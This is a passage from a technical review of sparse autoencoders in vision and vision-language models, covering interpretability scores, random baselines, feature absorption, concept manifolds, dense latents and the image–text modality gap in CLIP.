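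Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that MS was designed for single latents, and an average can hide a few clear ones among many poor ones. The bird photographs are also a hard test for MS because any two of them look fairly alike. That similarity does not explain the result on COCO, which contains many kinds of scene.

Matching and TAPAScore, the two scores that passed the control, do not always agree. With 32 active latents per image, enlarging the dictionary from 128 to 4,096 latents lowers the share of active latents from 25 to 0.8 per cent. For TopK SAEs on CLIP and birds, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved with size and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that, TAPAScore declined for TopK and BatchTopK, and for JumpReLU at 4,096 latents.

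So a larger and proportionally sparser dictionary can match the labels better while responding less reliably when the labelled thing changes. The decline was milder with DINOv2, where Matryoshka SAEs on birds got their best TAPAScores at the largest sizes. Overfitting may explain part of the decline on birds, because CUB is a small dataset and some larger dictionaries reconstructed new bird images worse than smaller ones did.

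The cleanest test of sparsity in the study fixed the network, the SAE type and the number of latents (1,024), and varied K, the number of active latents, from 8 to 128. On birds, matching was best with K at 16 or 32 and fell sharply above that. On COCO, it was stable up to 32 and then fell. TAPAScore peaked at 32 on COCO. On birds it was highest at low K, with a peak at 16 under one matching rule and erratic results under another. In the experiments by Pach and colleagues, MS instead kept rising as K fell to 1.

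The peak on birds may partly reflect the number of labels per photograph. An average CUB photograph has about 32 attributes, so a code with far fewer active latents can't easily cover them all. But K = 32 also did well on COCO, where each photograph has far fewer labels.

In the main comparisons of dictionary sizes, the SAEs scored well below a linear classifier trained to predict each attribute directly from the network's own vector. So neither single latents nor small groups of them captured all the information about the attributes in that vector. We also can't tell from the labels whether the unmatched latents are meaningless, since some may respond to things that nobody labelled.

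### Predicting activations from a description

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Autointerpretability Score (AIS), developed for language models, to SAEs that encode patch tokens. This method needs no fixed list of labels.

They divide each image into a 4×4 grid and have LLaVA write a caption for each square. Gemma, a language model from Google, then reads the captions for five images that strongly activate a latent, along with the latent's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10. It writes a one-sentence description of what the latent responds to. Using only this description and the captions of ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, Gemma predicts the activation in each of the 160 squares. AIS is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

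A latent can score high even if its description is incomplete. Gemma described one latent as responding mainly to green vegetation, and the latent's AIS was 0.76. But the examples Gemma had seen included a patch of blue and white sky with an activation of 6, the same as a curled green leaf. A low score is ambiguous too, because the captions may leave out the property the latent responds to. For example, a latent for a particular texture will look unpredictable if LLaVA describes only colours.

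When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions for one SAE, the mean AIS fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. But they report no AIS for an untrained SAE. A random direction in a network's space might also separate water from branches well enough for Gemma to describe it, so we don't know how much of a typical AIS comes from training the SAE.

To compare AIS with human judgement, the team asked people to do the same task for two latents, one for branches and one for water. People looked at the images instead of captions and used three levels of activation. The team kept 16 of the 21 participants, leaving out those whose descriptions were missing or very vague, and excluded six of the 20 test images, in which the latent's true scores were all zero. On the remaining 14 images, Gemma's scores correlated with people's at r = 0.62 (95 per cent interval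 0.13 to 0.87).

The correlation has a wide interval, and it shows only that Gemma and people tended to find the same images easy or hard, not that they agreed on which latents are clear. The survey could not test that agreement because it used only two latents, both easy to name. Gemma also predicted the activations better than people did, scoring 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water against human averages of 0.51 and 0.63, so AIS may overstate how useful a description is to a person.

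### Three levels of density

Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE types, three networks (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer) and three image collections. Each SAE had 12,288 latents. They computed AIS for up to 200 latents per SAE, choosing those with the highest average activation among latents that fired often enough. The table averages their results over the nine SAEs of each type.

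| SAE type | Share of latents active | Mean AIS | Mean MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.008 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

AIS does not rise steadily as the code gets sparser. The TopK SAEs are sparser than the ReLU ones but scored lower in all nine comparisons. Matching pursuit, by far the sparsest type, scored higher than ReLU in six of the nine.

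We can't attribute these differences to sparsity, because the type of SAE changes along with the density. Matching pursuit also trained for only 10 passes through the data, while the other types trained for 30. The ReLU SAEs are hardly sparse at all, and the TopK ones keep about 2,460 latents active on each patch, compared with 38 in the click study by Colin and colleagues. Only matching pursuit, with 100, is in the usual range for SAEs. The poor result for TopK is therefore weak evidence of how TopK performs at its usual settings.

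Chiaburu and colleagues also compared AIS and MS with reconstruction quality, density and three measures of the dictionary's structure. Neither score correlated strongly with any of these measures or with the other score. The correlation between mean AIS and mean MS, calculated from their published table, is −0.33.

They conclude that no single score of this kind is enough to verify interpretability. That is reasonable, but they compared averages for whole SAEs, which doesn't show whether AIS and MS would pick out the same latents within one SAE. The MS values also can't be compared across networks, because the team measured image similarity with a different model for each network. Changing that model alone can shift MS a great deal, as it did for CLIP's original neurons.

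### Firing rate and the Monosemanticity Score

The last column of the table shows that mean MS falls as the code gets sparser, and the same order holds for all nine combinations of network and image collection. Pach and colleagues instead found that sparser codes had higher scores. The results probably conflict because the two teams divide by different quantities.

Suppose there are 1,000 images. Latent P fires at full strength on 10 of them, and each pair of those 10 has a similarity of 0.8. Latent Q fires at full strength on 500 images, and each pair of those has a similarity of 0.2. Of the 999,000 ordered pairs of different images, P is active on both images in 90 (10 × 9), and Q in 249,500 (500 × 499).

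| | P: 10 similar images | Q: 500 dissimilar images |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of weighted similarities | 72 | 49,900 |
| Divided by all pairs | 0.00007 | 0.05 |
| Divided by total joint activation | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Dividing by the number of all pairs makes Q look about 700 times as monosemantic as P, because the result is roughly the similarity multiplied by the square of the firing rate. Dividing by the total joint activation instead ranks P above Q, as the score's name suggests.

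The formula in Pach and colleagues' published paper divides by the joint activation, and only this version fits the scores they report. Chiaburu and colleagues print a formula that divides by all pairs instead. They probably used it, since their shortcut for computing the score also divides by all pairs. They report mean scores from 0.0004 to 0.106 and contrast these with a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for Pach and colleagues. They present the gap as a difference between SAEs trained on patches and those trained on whole images.

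The difference in formula could explain most of the gap between Chiaburu and colleagues' scores and those of Pach and colleagues. Chiaburu and colleagues also scored DINOv2's own neurons on birds at four layers, and the results ranged only from 0.060 to 0.061. The all-pairs formula would produce this if the neurons' rescaled responses average about one half. The average weight of a pair is then one quarter, and every neuron scores about a quarter of the average similarity between two bird photographs, whatever it responds to. Dividing by the joint activation would turn 0.06 into about 0.24, well within the range that Pach and colleagues found for the averages of their SAEs. It would also remove the basis for Chiaburu and colleagues' finding that raw neurons have higher MS than SAE latents. The networks, images and similarity models differ as well, so we would have to recompute both sets of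 scores with one formula to know how much each difference contributes.

The choice of formula also affects what we can conclude from the control. Klotz and colleagues describe MS in words, without a formula. If they divided by all pairs, their trained and untrained SAEs could get similar scores just because the latents in both fire equally often on average. In that case, the similar scores would be evidence against the all-pairs version, but we still wouldn't know how well the published version performs.

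The published version also has a weakness, since it favours latents that hardly ever fire. A latent that fires on only two photographs, near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.98, scores 0.98. Latents that fire at random can score well in the same way. Suppose the 1,000 images come from 100 classes of ten. Two images chosen at random belong to the same class 0.9 per cent of the time, so among 10,000 latents that each fire on two random images, about 90 will fire on a matching pair. A latent that fires on 50 random images has almost no chance of scoring as well.

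Random firing should therefore raise the highest scores in a large dictionary but leave the mean near the average similarity of all pairs. The means Pach and colleagues found at different values of K appear to be well above that average, so random firing can't explain their main result. An untrained SAE would be a stricter control, because its latents respond to directions in CLIP's space and should group images better than chance. A fair comparison would match each trained latent with an untrained one that fires on the same number of images.

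### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Another control is to randomize one part of an SAE and train the rest. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly with the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, so their figures don't apply directly to images.

With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a fixed random direction, and training can change only its threshold and the decoder. With a frozen decoder, training determines when a latent fires, but the direction it adds to the reconstruction stays random. With a "soft-frozen" decoder, training can change each direction as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at or above 0.8. The table shows results for a BatchTopK SAE with an average of 160 active latents on a middle layer of Gemma.

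| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Predicting a label from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact and no others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Guessing would give 0.50 in the second row. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe latents and then use the descriptions to decide which texts activate them. The model's accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. They conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs and that current scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

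"Match" is too strong a word for some of these results. The main comparison uses the best frozen version for each score, and no single version did best on all of them. Across models, layers and SAE types, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than a frozen version in 21 of 30 comparisons on predicting labels and 20 of 30 on editing.

The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to a random one, so each decoder vector has room for a large component of a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting direction, but a latent can be useful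 without so close a match because its encoder can learn freely when to fire.

The frozen encoder is the closest of the three to the untrained SAE for judging whether a latent's activity is readable, because it fixes in advance what each latent responds to. About 30 per cent of its latents still scored above 0.7 accuracy in the description test, so a good description of one latent is weak evidence that training found a feature, even though the fully trained SAE did much better on average.

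Reconstruction is a poor guide too, because an SAE can have the right sparsity and reconstruct its input reasonably well while missing nearly all the features it was meant to find. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered almost every one, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

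In their only image comparison, Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs that Joseph and colleagues had trained on four layers of CLIP with SAEs of the same design but random weights. For latents that fired on fewer than 0.1 per cent of images, they looked at images across several levels of activation, not just the strongest. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 had clearer themes than the random ones, but the difference was not always sharp, and many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They judged this by eye and reported no scores, so it is much weaker evidence than the controls that Klotz and colleagues ran on whole SAEs. Neither team trained a vision SAE with a frozen random encoder, which would show how much of a latent's apparent meaning comes from CLIP's space and how much from the directions the encoder learns in that space.

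## When does the demand for sparsity distort the features?

An SAE that clearly beats an untrained one can still learn the wrong features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents, and the code that does this best does not necessarily have one latent for each concept in the network. Most of the evidence comes from language models and from artificial data, where researchers know which features the SAE should find. Several studies from 2026 report similar distortions in image models.

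### A bird latent that misses parrots

Suppose a network represents "bird" as a direction b and whatever sets parrots apart from other birds as a direction p, where b and p are perpendicular unit vectors. A photograph of a sparrow gives the activation b, and a photograph of a parrot gives b + p. An SAE can code the parrot in two ways.

| Code for the parrot | Active latents | L1 | Error | "Bird" latent |
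|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for b and one for p | 2 | 2 | 0 | fires |
| One latent for b + p, scaled to length 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | silent |

The second code is sparser by either measure and loses nothing, so training favours it. The "bird" latent then fires on sparrows, owls and gulls but not on parrots.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, as "parrot" occurs only with "bird", the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. The direction of the latent for the specific feature became the sum of the two features' directions.

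They found the same pattern in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent fired on words that start with S, with an F1-score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "starts with S" component in the direction of the "short" latent was about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly. Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter more than switching off any other latent. When they first removed its "starts with S" component, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

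Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and one other latent dominates. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for language SAEs, also counts partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.

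A latent's top images do not reveal absorption. The images that most strongly activate the "bird" latent all show birds, so its precision looks perfect even though absorption lowers its hit rate. In Gemma, SAEs with a low L0 tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and a low hit rate, while SAEs with a high L0 tended to have the reverse.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) measure absorption in image models without using labels. They pair parent latents with child latents, such as "tennis" with "tennis racket", and record how often the parent fires when the child does. They also look for a softer form, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. For example, if the racket latent has activations of 1, 2 and 3 on three photographs and the tennis latent has 3, 2 and 1, the parent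 fires every time, but the rank correlation between the two is −1. Grandien and colleagues conclude that both forms systematically damage the hierarchies in current SAEs trained on visual data.

They also treat a latent with a lower Monosemanticity Score as more general. This measure is less convincing, because a latent that responds to unrelated things also scores low and could be mistaken for a general concept.

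*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) is more positive, reporting that SAEs capture complex semantic structure. It looks in DINOv2 for latents that match general concepts in WordNet, the hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its classes. Both findings can be true, because the latent that best matches "bird" may still fail to activate on parrots.

### Splitting a concept, and splitting an object

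As a dictionary grows, several specific latents often replace a general one. Chanin and colleagues give the example of "math" splitting into "algebra" and "geometry", and credit Trenton Bricken and colleagues with first describing this feature splitting, in 2023 work on language models. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a split as a set of specific latents that together cover what the general latent covered, with almost no overlap.

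Splitting does less harm than absorption because the split latents can be recombined. In one SAE for Gemma, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with lower-case and capital L, which together predicted the first letter much better than either did alone. With absorption, a "bird" latent that fails to fire on parrots still looks complete, so nobody has a reason to search for the missing cases.

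SAEs for images can also break up a single object. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) shows latents for DINOv2 whose maps have holes inside the object they should cover, while different latents respond to neighbouring patches of the same region. One cause is that the usual training objective adds up a separate loss for each patch. Shuffling the patches of an image leaves the total unchanged, so a latent that covers a whole lawn scores no better than one that covers scattered pieces of it. Yet neighbouring patches carry information about each other. In DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image.

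These holes make locality a less reliable sign of readability. If two latents each respond with uniform strength wherever they fire, one that covers half of a dog has a higher Hoyer score than one that covers the whole dog, so it counts as more local even though it is the worse dog detector.

### Merged concepts and the wrong K

Concepts that often occur together can end up in one latent. Suppose that "water" is the direction (1, 0) and "boat" is (0, 1), and that every boat in a collection is on water. A photograph of open water gives (1, 0), and a photograph of a boat gives (1, 1). If the SAE has only one latent for both concepts, the total squared error over one photograph of each kind is 1 when the latent has the "water" direction and 0.5 when it has the direction of "boat on water". The error is lowest, at 0.38, for the direction (0.85, 0.53), which matches neither kind of photograph.

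*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes this compromise and attributes it to the reconstruction loss combined with too few latents. In its experiments with artificial data, an SAE with enough latents learned the true features even though they were correlated.

A shortage of active latents has a similar effect, even when the dictionary is large enough. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with different values of K on artificial data built from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With K = 11, the SAE learned every feature correctly. With K = 18, some latents mixed features, but many were correct. With K = 5, every latent was affected. Latents included part of any feature that tended to occur with their own, and subtracted part of any that tended not to. In an image model, this could produce a "boat" latent that includes some "water" and subtracts a little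 "forest".

Training mixes features at a low K because mixing reduces the reconstruction error. With K = 5, an SAE with the correct dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE, whose latents were mixed, had 2.73. In a smaller experiment with two active features on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE from the correct dictionary and set K to 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. Comparing SAEs by reconstruction at a low K would therefore lead to rejecting the correct one. Even in the sparsest possible code, with one active latent per input, the latents barely resembled the true features.

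In a real network, nobody knows the right K. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest checking how similar the dictionary's directions are, since latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, the average similarity was lowest at the correct K. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and small groups of latents predicted labels best near that point. Since L0 values below 100 are common, they infer that most SAEs used on language models have an L0 that is too low.

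The figure of 200 may not apply to images, and even in language it is only a rough guide because some of the similarity curves are nearly flat over a wide range. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, so a single K may be too low for some latents and too high for others.

Scores based on image similarity are poor at detecting merged concepts. The top images for a latent that mixes "boat" and "water" would all show boats on water, so the latent could have a high Monosemanticity Score and people would easily recognise it. Pach and colleagues found that this score rose as K fell to 1, but merging could have increased too. Editing an image to remove only the boat is a better test. When Klotz and colleagues made such edits to everyday scenes, the SAE with K = 32 did better than those with a lower K.

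### Tiles on a circle

Many properties of images vary continuously, such as the direction an object faces. Suppose a network represents this direction as a point on a circle of radius 1. If an SAE has m evenly spaced latents and only one may be active, its error is largest for points halfway between two latents. These points are at an angle of π/m from the nearest latent, so the error is sin(π/m), which is 0.38 for 8 latents and 0.10 for 32. Two signed coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle, reconstruct every point exactly, but both are non-zero almost everywhere on the circle.

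An SAE's latents usually can't be negative, so it needs four of them (right, left, up and down) to represent two signed coordinates. Two are active at most points, and each fires on half of the circle. But an SAE with 32 narrow latents can also rebuild every point exactly from two neighbouring latents. The two codes have the same reconstruction error and the same L0, so neither measure favours the four-latent code, which splits the circle less. An L1 penalty favours the 32-latent code because its activations have a smaller sum. Halfway between two neighbouring latents, they sum to 1.005, compared with 1.41 for the four-latent code.

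Each of the 32 latents would look like a tidy feature, such as "faces left" or "three-quarter view", and would get good scores from people and similarity measures. But the list of latents would not show that they are all positions on one scale.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this problem for concept manifolds, meaning curved, low-dimensional shapes along which a network represents a concept. They generated data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, and trained TopK SAEs with different values of k. Small, fixed groups of latents captured whole shapes best when k was about 4. At lower values, the shapes were shattered among unrelated groups. At higher values, many redundant latents fired on each point and became less specific, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. (They describe raising k as "increasing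 sparsity", although it makes the code denser.)

They then examined five types of SAE on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which represents years, temperatures and days of the week along curves. Moving the model's activity along such a curve, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed its output smoothly, so the curves affect what the model does. None of the SAEs captured the curves compactly. Most had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that responded to the decade.

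Bhalla and colleagues partly reassembled such curves by checking which latents fire together and which exclude one another. Comparing the latents' directions worked less well, because latents covering different parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. They consider the first method a workaround, since latents that respond to several things blur the pattern.

Tiling may also explain one of the best-known cases of readable units in vision, the curve detectors in InceptionV1. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026) shows that each of these neurons covers a narrow range of orientations. A TopK SAE fills most of the gaps between them but still uses a separate latent for each range. Each detector is easy to understand, but someone studying them one by one could miss that the network represents orientation as a single continuous variable.

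### Latents that fire too often to look like features

The four wide latents on the circle each fire half the time and form two opposite pairs. Researchers have often suspected that latents this dense are training artifacts and have tried to remove them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tested this suspicion in language models, counting a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

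In the main experiment, the researchers removed all the directions that the dense latents covered from the activations at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still had many dense ones. The density therefore comes from the network's activity rather than from training alone. Most latents that fired on more than 30 per cent of tokens also had a partner that pointed in nearly the opposite direction, as on the circle.

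Some of these latents have a clear role. One group tracks how far a word is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Every word has such a position, so there is no reason to expect these latents to be rarely active. Another group makes the model more likely to choose a next word that begins with a particular letter. Switching off one pair changed how certain the model was of its next word. But the researchers explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. These results justify examining dense latents before discarding them, but don't show that any given one has a meaning.

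There is less evidence from vision. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports opposite pairs in a dictionary for DINOv2 and interprets them as the two ends of one semantic scale. Opposite pairs tend to be dense in language models, but finding them in DINOv2 doesn't establish that they are dense there. Lim and colleagues observed that CLIP's frequent, strong latents were easier to interpret, which also counts against discarding dense latents, but the click study by Colin and colleagues excluded the densest ones.

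### Changing what has to be sparse

These problems don't require researchers to give up sparsity. Several designs keep it but change what the code must do with few active parts.

The nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE work against absorption. Suppose the "bird" latent is in the first group and the "parrot" latent is in a later one. When the SAE has to rebuild a parrot from the first group alone, the squared error is 1 if "bird" fires and 2 if it doesn't. Training therefore favours keeping "bird" active, and "parrot" then only needs to add what is special about parrots. But the limit on active latents still favours a single combined latent, so the result depends on how the two pressures balance. Grandien and colleagues included designs that impose a hierarchy among the SAEs they tested, and absorption remained a problem.

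Other designs address the holes in objects. Mencattini and colleagues divide each patch's code into a smooth part, which is penalised for differing from the neighbours' codes, and a local part for edges and small objects. On artificial data, this recovered the true concepts better than ordinary SAEs in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, it made features more interpretable by their measures under all four sparsity rules they tried, but reconstructed fine spatial detail less well. *CFM* (2026) smooths CLIP's patch tokens before a Matryoshka SAE encodes them, using similarities from DINO to decide which patches belong together.

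To represent continuous properties, Fel and colleagues group the dictionary's directions into blocks. In two of their three versions, the encoder keeps the k blocks with the largest L2 norms and sets the others to zero. The code is sparse across blocks but dense within them, since every coordinate in an active block can be non-zero, and can be negative. A block's norm measures how strongly a concept is present, and its coordinates indicate which variety of the concept it is. A block with two coordinates could represent the whole circle of facing directions.

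On artificial data made by adding known shapes together, the three versions recovered an average of 93 to 97 per cent of each shape's variance, while a TopK SAE recovered about 53 per cent. This test favours the block design because the data fit its assumptions.

DINOv3 is a harder test because nobody knows its true features. Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy, including the bits needed to correct the code's reconstruction error. Blocks save bits because fewer active units have to be identified. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits, whereas specifying which 40 of 4,000 latents are active takes about 319. Descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Even blocks with 16 dimensions available used only about three on average.

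A single block also covered all the curve orientations in InceptionV1. To look for other continuous properties, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models with the sun in different positions and searched DINOv3's blocks for ones that varied with the light. One block tracked the object's brightness and another the amount of shadow, and both fired on every model. Some of this agreement comes from choosing the best blocks after the fact, but a chance match is less likely to hold across twelve objects. A search for rare features could miss properties like these, since nearly every photograph has some lighting.

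With blocks of four and k = 64, the maps of active blocks were about five times smoother than those of an ordinary SAE. But this compares 64 active blocks with 64 active latents, so the block code can use 256 non-zero numbers while the SAE uses 64. Single blocks were also better than single latents at detecting ImageNet classes. Neither result measures how well people can read a block. Reading a block takes more work than reading a latent, because people have to learn what changes along about three dimensions as well as what makes the block fire.

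## Do sparse features mean the same in images and in text?

A latent can be sparse and easy to interpret in one modality but have no meaning in the other. For example, a latent that fires on every photograph of a bird may not fire on the sentence "a bird on a branch". This would not matter in a network that only processes images, but CLIP has to place a photograph close to its caption, and researchers often name its image latents by finding the closest word.

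Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported encouraging early evidence in 2021, when they described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP's image encoder. One responded to pictures of spiders, to the comic-book character Spider-Man and to the word "spider" written in a picture. This shows that the image encoder can connect the look of a word with the thing it names, but it doesn't show whether a caption that passes through the text encoder activates the same feature.

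### The modality gap

Images and captions occupy separate regions of CLIP's shared space, a pattern that Weixin Liang and colleagues called the modality gap in 2022. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap on COCO. Pairs of photographs and pairs of captions each had an average cosine similarity of around 0.3, while the average between photographs and captions was close to zero. CLIP can still match photographs to captions because a photograph only has to be closer to its own caption than to other captions.

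To see how this affects a sparse code, suppose an embedding has three coordinates, where the first depends only on modality and the other two stand for "dog" and "car".

| Input | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | (0.5, 1, 0) |
| Caption "a dog" | (−0.5, 1, 0) |
| Photograph of a car | (0.5, 0, 1) |
| Caption "a car" | (−0.5, 0, 1) |

The dog photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to its own caption, 0.2 to the car photograph and −0.2 to the car caption, so matching photographs to captions works. An SAE with four latents can reconstruct all four embeddings perfectly in two ways. It can have latents for "dog", "car", "photograph" and "caption", so each input activates two latents with a total activation of 1.5. Or it can have one latent for each embedding, so each input activates one latent with an activation of 1.12.

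The second code is sparser by both L0 and L1, so training favours it, for the same reason that it favours a single latent for "parrot". The latent for the dog caption fires on one input in four and has a clear meaning in text, but it never fires on photographs. The codes of the dog photograph and its caption share no active latent, so their similarity is 0, although the original embeddings had a similarity of 0.6.

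### Scoring a latent in two modalities

The simplest measure is the modality score. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su et al., 2025) defines it as a latent's mean activation on images divided by the sum of its mean activations on images and on text. A latent with a score of 1 fires only on images, and one with a score of 0 fires only on text.

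The next table shows that a latent can score 0.5 without having a single meaning. It uses four photographs (a dog, a car, a beach and a kitchen), each with a matching caption, and assumes that the latents fire with equal strength. The last column gives the correlation between each latent's activations on the photographs and on their captions.

| Latent fires on | Modality score | Correlation on matched pairs |
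|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph and dog caption | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dog photograph and car caption | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| Dog photograph only | 1 | undefined |
| Dog caption only | 0 | undefined |

The last two latents have no defined correlation between their activations on photographs and on captions, because each is constant in one modality. But the third latent's activations on photographs have a correlation of 1 with the fourth latent's activations on captions. Two latents that each vary in only one modality can therefore form a matching pair.

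Papadimitriou and colleagues look for such pairs with a Bridge Score. For latents i and j, they average the product of i's activation on an image and j's activation on its caption, then multiply that average by the cosine similarity of the two latents' directions. Unlike a correlation, the average doesn't correct for how often the latents fire, so two latents that fire on nearly everything can get a high score without sharing a concept.

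*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) extends the Monosemanticity Score to two modalities by comparing the images that activate a latent with the texts that activate it. A latent that fires in only one modality scores 0. The second latent in the table would get a low score, since a photograph of a dog has little in common with a caption about a car. The similarities come from a multimodal model that may have its own modality gap, so a latent's image–text score is hard to compare with its image–image score.

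### Most latents serve one modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on the embeddings of four models (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2), using 600,000 embeddings from COCO. In all four, most latents had modality scores near 0 or 1. The pattern was stronger when they weighted latents by mean activation, so the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction respond almost exclusively to images or to text. Varying the training mixture from five images per text to five texts per image changed the number of latents for each modality, but the most active latents stayed much the same.

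The directions of these latents are less divided between images and text than their activity is. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each direction as a classifier, projecting embeddings onto it to separate images from text. Many directions did this well, but a substantial number did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2.

They attribute the mismatch to the rule that decides which latents may fire. Suppose the "dog" latent gets a value of 0.6 from both a photograph of a dog and its caption, so its value doesn't depend on modality. If the highest-valued other latent gets 0.5 on the photograph and 0.8 on the caption, a TopK rule with k = 1 selects "dog" only for the photograph. Another possible cause is that an SAE's encoder and dictionary are separate matrices, so a latent's dictionary direction can be neutral between modalities while the encoder weights that activate it respond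 to modality.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, using the 1,024 output dimensions of a CLIP model. For each dimension, they computed the image's share of the combined absolute activation, averaged over more than 10,000 matched image-text pairs. They classified dimensions whose share is more than one standard deviation above the mean as image-dominant, those more than one below it as text-dominant, and the rest as cross-modal.

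Their examples show that a unit's meaning can differ between modalities. The texts that most activated one text-dominant dimension were about couples cuddling and hugging, while most of its top images simply contained red. Someone who saw only the images would call it a colour detector.

The counts are less reliable. Yan and colleagues describe cross-modal dimensions as the majority, but their table lists 426 image-dominant, 554 text-dominant and only 44 cross-modal ones. These numbers can't follow from the stated rule, because that many scores so far from the mean would make the standard deviation larger than it is. Their ablation supports the categories only modestly. Removing the image-dominant dimensions lowered accuracy on an image-classification task from 77.6 to 75.0 per cent, compared with 75.7 when they removed the same number at random. For text, removing the text-dominant dimensions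 lowered accuracy from 71.3 to 68.3 per cent, compared with 69.3 for random removal.

They also found that an SAE's features had more coherent top images and top texts than CLIP's own dimensions did. But they scored each modality separately, so a feature whose top images are all red and whose top texts are all about hugging could score well on both.

### Is the split in CLIP or in the autoencoder?

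If the split comes from how SAEs are trained, a better SAE should remove it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) offers some support for this. It reports that on the same four models, a matching-pursuit SAE had a much flatter distribution of modality scores than standard SAEs, with many latents near 0.5. Some of those latents could still respond to different things in images and text.

Kaushik and colleagues also blame training for the split. They prove that if a fully split dictionary exists for a set of matched pairs, there is another dictionary in which the codes of every pair overlap, with one more active latent per input. But the proof allows one extra latent for every pair, so a million captioned images could need a million more latents. It shows that shared codes are possible, but not that a compact set of shared concepts exists.

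Their practical remedy is a penalty, Σ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²), that is lower when the matched codes z and w share latents. If an image and its caption activate different latents, each with strength 1, the penalty is 2. If they activate the same latent, it is 1.41. They also hide the same random subset of latents from both inputs during training. To test how well the codes match across modalities, they classified ImageNet images by comparing each image's code with the codes of the class names. Accuracy rose from 30.3 per cent with a standard TopK SAE to 37.3 per cent, still far below the 68.6 per cent of CLIP's dense embeddings.

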